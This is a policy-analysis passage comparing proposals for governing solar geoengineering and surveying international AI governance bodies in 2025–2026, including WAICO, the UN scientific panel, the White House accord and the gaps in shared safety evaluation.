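Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could geoengineer the climate if nobody opposed it. Far fewer could probably do it against opposition, because the country would have to keep a fleet of specialized high-altitude aircraft flying for decades while others threatened sanctions or worse. The United States, China, Russia and perhaps India could withstand that pressure, as could a few European countries acting together.

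A non-use agreement would at first attract mainly governments with no plans to use solar geoengineering. African environment ministers called for one in 2023. More than 600 academics support the idea, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use*. But without the strongest states, it could end up like the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. There is reason to expect somewhat better, because no government would have to give up anything it already has. If European countries joined, a free driver might also lose access to aircraft parts, patents and skilled researchers in much of the world, which would slow it down even if it never signed.

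The polycentric proposal contains no prohibition, so it could not strictly bind any state, but it would provide information. A state could not secretly cool the planet for long, because satellites would soon detect a large layer of new particles. Preparations are easier to hide or misread. In one of four scenarios for 2036 in the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the claim. Shared monitoring and a register of research would make such accusations easier to check.

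A central assembly could legally bind the strongest states, but only after they gave up their freedom to act alone. Recent role-playing exercises suggest how hard that would be. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other actors. None of the groups agreed on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. Sovereignty and strategic rivalry drove the talks more than climate concerns did, and players exploited the unclear distinction between research and deployment to protect domestic experiments. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves were at a disadvantage.

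Three exercises with volunteers cannot predict what real governments would do. ARIA, a British government research agency, also has an interest in the finding that more independent science would help, because it is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research. The result is still hard to reconcile with hopes for a universal assembly, because the players could not agree even without voters or generals to answer to.

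The models and the record both point to a narrower agreement among the half-dozen powers able to act. Each would promise not to begin large-scale cooling without the others' consent. They could monitor one another by satellite and punish violations, so the agreement would have the enforcement that the universal proposals lack. But the group would also be the small, powerful coalition that Ricke and colleagues describe. If its members agreed on a target temperature, they could use the agreement to cool the planet together, and they would have good reason to exclude other states.

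A duty to give notice would be an easier start. Governments could promise to announce any outdoor release above a certain size and allow other countries to monitor it. The United States and Canada agreed in 1975 to notify each other of weather modification that might affect the other country, so at least one of the states most able to act has accepted such a duty before. The promise would not stop a determined free driver, but a government with no plans to cool the planet would give up almost nothing by making it, so a refusal would give other governments reason to worry.

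## Artificial intelligence: is the patchwork organizing itself?

Artificial intelligence has more than a hundred institutions of its own, while solar geoengineering has almost none. Governments have founded several of the most prominent AI institutions since 2025. These bodies have divided up the work and adjusted to one another without a central authority, as defenders of overlapping institutions expect, but mostly among governments that already agreed. Rivalry between the American and Chinese camps has produced offers of training and computing power, but no body that both countries allow to check their most advanced systems.

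### Mapping more than a hundred institutions

*Mapping global AI governance* (Lewin Schmitt, 2022) sorted initiatives by who led them and whether they worked within existing organizations. It found the first signs of consolidation, with the OECD near the centre because governments respected its expertise and used its AI principles. The paper predates ChatGPT, the AI safety summits and most of the bodies discussed below, so it is now mainly a record of what observers expected.

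*The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, 2025) is the first systematic study of the subject and codes more than a hundred institutions. According to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), these institutions are not arranged in a hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe, and divide the work only weakly by function. An earlier paper, Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, maps the field by scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, using data from 2015 to 2024.

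The institutions are concentrated in Europe, but few of the leading developers are there. Counting institutions also gives a small expert network the same weight as an organization with a treaty and a budget. A region can therefore have many institutions but little control over the technology.

A weak division of labour is inefficient, but it could improve safety if several bodies checked the same systems independently. Few of these bodies examine AI systems, so most of the overlap is in advice and principles. The weak division of labour may also reflect an early stage, since trade institutions took decades to settle into their roles. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) still describes the arrangements as nascent. Researchers would need to repeat the coding every few years to see whether the roles are becoming more distinct, which would suggest that the arrangements are organizing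 themselves.

### Fifteen instruments on two scales

Guey and colleagues studied a smaller sample to find out what the institutions stand for. In June 2026, a month before governments founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, they compared China's plans for it with 14 other prominent instruments. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They published their data so that others could check the scores.

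They recorded whether an instrument admits any state, only states in one region, or only states with certain values or capabilities. A "formalization" score from 0 to 5 counts how many of five features an instrument has: a budget, rules for voting, a secretariat, a published charter and a settled list of members. Finally, they scored the emphasis on seven groups of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into an index:

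orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2, for an instrument concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with sovereignty, development and openness. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body any state may join. These are nine of the fifteen:

| Instrument | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
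|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | States with certain capabilities | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
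| African Union AI strategy | One region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Bodies that screen members for shared values emphasize rights and safety, while those open to any state give more weight to development and sovereignty. The four instruments with a values test average −1.25, and the four open ones average about +1.1. The open group still averages +0.5 without the two Chinese proposals, so those proposals do not explain the whole pattern.

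Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organization to combine open membership with an agenda centred on development. They call this a second pole in AI governance. They do not count the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that is open to all states and has long worked on the digital divide, because they regard it as a technical agency rather than a general AI organization.

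The index has a serious flaw for studying catastrophic risk. It combines rights and safety in one term, so the score alone cannot show whether an institution prioritizes preventing disasters. A body that fully emphasized sovereignty, development, openness and safety but ignored rights would score +2, the same as WAICO. So would a body that emphasized only sovereignty and development.

The index also has three positive terms and only two negative ones, so an instrument that emphasized all five principles equally would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's score is exactly +1. Guey and colleagues place UNESCO near the centre, even though they count bodies at −1 as part of the rights-and-safety group. If UNESCO counted as development-oriented, the supposedly empty position would already be filled, though by a recommendation rather than a standing AI organization.

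Small errors matter on such a coarse scale. Raising one of UNESCO's positive scores by half a point would bring it level with China's 2023 initiative. Researchers usually guard against such errors by having several people code the same texts separately and measuring how often they agree. Guey and colleagues did not do this and acknowledge the limitation. They also compared a founding statement for WAICO with detailed legal texts for several others, and organizations tend to promise something to everyone in their early statements.

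The formalization score does not measure power either. The OECD principles score 4 even though the OECD cannot punish a government for ignoring them. Of the fifteen, only the EU AI Act allows a regulator to fine a developer.

### Members, powers and binding force

The table covers the main arrangements founded or agreed since 2025, along with two older ones that overlap with them.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can do | Binding? | Who is missing |
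|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts acting as individuals | Assess research and report | No | Developers, which have no duty to give it data |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discuss policy | No | Developers, except as guests |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Coordinate policy, train people, match suppliers with users | A treaty, but not in force by 10 November 2026 | The United States, Britain, Japan, India, every EU member, and American developers |
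| White House accord | The US government and American companies | Set up safety teams and outside audits | No | Chinese and European developers, other governments |
| Bridgetown summit, Barbados | More than 250 delegates | Issue appeals | No | Anyone with a duty to act on them |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU | Research and advise | No | China and Russia |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | States that ratify it, and the EU | Require parties to protect rights | Yes, once in force | China, and military AI |

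The UN General Assembly set the terms for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel summarizes evidence but cannot prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July. Neither body can require a developer to do anything, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, judges that neither can lead to binding regulation. They are the most inclusive of the new arrangements, since both the United States and China belong to the UN.

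China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 signatories by early August, and later reports give 38. About two-fifths of the world's people live in the 37 countries, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

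The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. According to Magliveras, its functions include building skills in poorer countries, coordinating governance rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source AI, but not inspecting developers or punishing states. This makes it a body for coordination and sharing benefits, very different from the AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency that some centralizers want.

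WAICO's members meet in a Council, which has a quorum when two-thirds of them attend. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could make a decision. A single objector therefore could not block decisions, as can happen under the Biological Weapons Convention. Members could also outvote China, WAICO's host and founder, though they might hesitate if they depended on Chinese money or technology.

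WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin work. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first signatory to approve the agreement. A low threshold avoids the kind of delay the Kyoto Protocol faced, but a three-member organization would hardly be a world body. Its quorum would be two, and if only two members voted, both would have to agree to reach the required two-thirds. Magliveras's warning that one member could take decisions alone is therefore mistaken.

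WAICO's funding may affect its independence more than its voting rules do. Members will pay dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Council may also accept contributions from companies and individuals, as long as they do not distort the organization's aims. An AI company could therefore help fund a body that writes standards for its products, unless the Council adopts strict conflict-of-interest rules.

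The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covers the other main group of developers. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, not only for systems far more capable than people. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

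The companies will choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees also has a reason to avoid upsetting it, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing. Even so, outside auditors with access to a company's records could learn more about dangerous systems than any of the international bodies in the table.

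Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 delegates from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Tan's Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Guterres told them that no single model of handling AI risk would suit every country. He still asked governments to develop a common framework, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

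Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action is an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Neither Guterres's request nor the Call to Action is binding.

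A year is very little time. After agreeing in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue, UN members took about 22 months to hold the first Dialogue, even though neither body has power over governments or companies. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica notes, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

### Three predictions about the Shanghai organization

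In their June draft, Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO and invited readers to check them against its founding agreement and membership. First, most of its members would be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies. Second, WAICO would set no political or values test for entry. Third, few of its members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI.

The membership list supports the first prediction. Of the 37 countries that SESEC names, 13 are in Africa, 16 in Asia and five in Latin America and the Caribbean. None belongs to the G7 or the EU, and 34 are outside the Global Partnership. But the prediction was fairly safe, because Guey and colleagues already knew the reported regional spread of the countries China had invited. China and Russia also don't fit well in a group of countries left behind in AI, especially China, whose developers are among the world's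 best.

The text of the founding agreement supports the second prediction. It opens membership to all states and lists no criteria, but the Council must approve each application, so members could still reject an applicant for political reasons. An application from a state that China or Russia dislikes would be a better test of the prediction than the text.

To join the Global Partnership, a state must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI based on human rights, and have qualified experts to nominate. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* adds that annual dues are €20,000 and that existing members must approve new ones by consensus. One member can therefore block an applicant, whereas WAICO can decide on admission by a two-thirds vote.

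The third prediction also holds. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both groups. If the 37 WAICO countries and the Global Partnership's 46 were independent random selections from the UN's 193 members, about nine would be expected to belong to both:

37 × 46 / 193 ≈ 8.8.

Guey and colleagues said that a small overlap would reflect states' own choices. That is a good explanation for the 43 Global Partnership countries that had not joined WAICO, which has no values test to keep them out. It is a weaker explanation for the 34 WAICO countries outside the Global Partnership, because some might have wanted to join but could not meet its conditions. Most UN members, 113 in all, were in neither group.

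The predictions also don't cover how WAICO will behave. It could be a rival to Western bodies, a partner for the UN, or a place where developing countries work out common positions before going to larger forums. Guey and colleagues favour the last, calling WAICO "a caucus with an address". The agreement is consistent with that description, but also with an organization that mainly promotes Chinese technical standards. SESEC, which reports on standards for European organizations, raises that possibility and leaves it open.

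Some of the June scores are already out of date. The agreement provides a charter, a secretariat, voting rules, a defined membership and a way to raise money, so WAICO would now score 4 or 5 for formalization instead of 1. It scores 1.00 for breadth because breadth is measured by who may join, but it still had fewer members than the Global Partnership, which scores 0.50.

### Are the institutions in conflict?

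Cihon and colleagues proposed judging a patchwork by whether its institutions conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps before those gaps become urgent. Conflict is most visible in the competition for members. In December 2025, the United States and six partners launched Pax Silica, a group focused on AI supply chains. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate American-led text, the AI Opportunity Statement.

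The US State Department then drafted a letter warning those 35 countries against "duplicative initiatives". The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* quotes a line from the draft, "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it about a month after the Shanghai signing. It is evidence of what some American officials wanted, but it had not yet forced any country to choose.

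Many governments seem to want a place in both camps. Three countries belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, and the OECD says Brazil and Indonesia are candidates to join it. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. These governments must see some benefit in each camp, and they have not yet had to obey contradictory rules.

So far the contradictions are mostly between aims. WAICO wants to spread access to AI and encourage open-source systems, whose weights anyone can download. China already does this on a large scale. The Next Web reports three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wide access helps countries that cannot build their own models, but it also makes dangerous uses harder to prevent, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

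Plans to share AI hardware could conflict with American export controls. Delegates in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of the chips that run advanced AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Those controls restrict who may buy or use the most advanced of these chips. A Caribbean pool that included Cuba, which is under an American embargo, could therefore put its suppliers in breach of American law. To avoid this, the organizers would have to exclude Cuba, use other chips or seek an American licence.

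Rules can differ without conflicting. In July 2026, participants at a Brookings Institution meeting discussed the cost to companies of divergent AI requirements. A developer that must pass one safety test in Europe and another in Japan pays more, but it can obey both laws, and the second test may find a danger that the first missed. The problem is more serious if one law requires a company to disclose records that another forbids it to share. For catastrophic risk, a shared test is an improvement only if it finds dangers at least as well as the separate tests it replaces.

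### Are they coordinating?

The clearest case of coordination is still the 2024 merger of the work of two friendly bodies, the Global Partnership and the OECD. A Cambridge study of regional forums outside the wealthy democracies found in 2025 that their approaches were also converging in practice. This suggests that governments can borrow useful rules from one another even when they disagree about principles. Convergence is most valuable when the shared rule is demanding, but regional bodies in places without leading developers have little chance to apply such a rule to the most dangerous systems.

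The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), another Cambridge publication, recommends building on practical agreement of this kind. It analyses 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and argues that governments should cooperate in specific areas without first agreeing on broad principles. China belongs to the UN and the World Trade Organization but not to the OECD or NATO, so the sample is better for studying Western cooperation than cooperation with China. Policy documents also show only what organizations intend to do, and some of those intentions will not be carried out.

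Under the WAICO agreement, the organization is to promote convergence with UN work on AI and cooperate with other international bodies. Magliveras reports a suggestion that China will instead use WAICO to influence the UN's discussions. The same activity could serve both purposes. If 38 countries arrived in Geneva with a common position, the Dialogue would be simpler and China would have more influence over it.

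The calendar for July 2026 shows how little coordination there was in practice. That month, governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, the WAICO signing and a high-level AI meeting in Shanghai, and UN talks on digital security in New York. A foreign ministry with one AI specialist would have struggled to prepare for all of them. Advocates of centralization predicted this burden, and the newest institutions have added to it.

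Common terms would be an easy way to coordinate, but they are still missing. Tan reports that Guterres asked for consistent terminology and for evaluations that countries can compare. The US government had just renamed all AI "Super Intelligence", a term that most researchers reserve for systems far beyond human ability. An agreement to restrict superintelligence could therefore cover almost every AI product or hardly any, depending on whose definition applied. Lawyers can solve this by defining the term in each text. The American order that changed the name avoided the problem by leaving the legal definition of AI unchanged.

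Countries that belong to more than one camp could help most with coordination. Brazil, for example, can bring WAICO a draft standard from the Global Partnership and report objections back before either body adopts it. If Washington did persuade its partners to leave overlapping groups, the camps would be more clearly separated, but fewer people could pass information between them.

### Are they filling gaps in time?

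The gap in access to AI has drawn the quickest response. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments in their sample made development a central aim, while six of the other seven did. WAICO now has a mandate to help poorer countries, and The Next Web cites Chinese state media reports of 5,000 training places for them. The Bridgetown summit also called for more investment in those countries. This is good evidence that dissatisfied states can create a body to do work that existing institutions neglected.

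Competition for members helps explain the result. A government gains supporters by offering training, chips and cheap models, so two rival camps may offer more than a single camp would. The same competition gives neither camp much reason to add strict safety rules, which might drive members away. A poor country may well choose an organization that provides computing power freely over one that first requires costly safeguards.

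Progress on safety is much patchier. At the summit, Guterres asked for a shared understanding of risks, independent evaluation of powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. His list is a convenient way to check progress because it is based on what safety requires rather than on what existing institutions do.

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of risks | UN panel, OECD experts, national institutes | Access to developers' confidential results |
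| Independent evaluation | Auditors under the White House accord, national institutes, EU regulators | Evaluators that the American and Chinese governments both accept |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Company disclosures, public databases, duties under some national and regional laws | A duty that covers every leading developer |
| Power to stop a dangerous system | National governments and the EU, within their own markets | Any shared procedure |

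The UN panel helps meet the first need, and governments created it before they agreed on any rules that would depend on it. But if its experts see only published research, they may learn about a danger only after several companies have built systems that pose it. Guterres could fix part of this by asking governments to require developers to share test results with the panel in confidence. But the United States opposes the panel, so it is unlikely to require this of the companies whose results matter most.

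The widest gap in AI governance is military use. WAICO, the UN panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian uses, and the Council of Europe convention leaves out national defence. The talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty, and they do not cover AI that plans attacks, analyses intelligence or searches for weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI, but they set no binding limits and require no inspections.

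The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, does little to close these gaps. By mid-2026 the EU had ratified it, while Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified it (Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each party decide how to apply those duties to private companies. It does not require governments to have inspectors who can examine frontier models.

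The separate arrangements leave an obvious gap in protection against a weakest-link danger. Even if the White House accord made every American developer careful, it would not cover Chinese developers, and WAICO has no power to inspect them.

Governments can start closing this gap without merging the camps. The American standards due in January 2027 could include a test for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, and WAICO's Council could recommend the same test to its members. Each country's own evaluators could then run the test and publish whether a system passed, without showing the system's weights to foreigners. Other governments would still have to trust the results, because a government could lie or give its evaluators a weaker version of the model. But shared tests would give American and Chinese officials specific results to compare, which declarations that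 AI should be safe do not.
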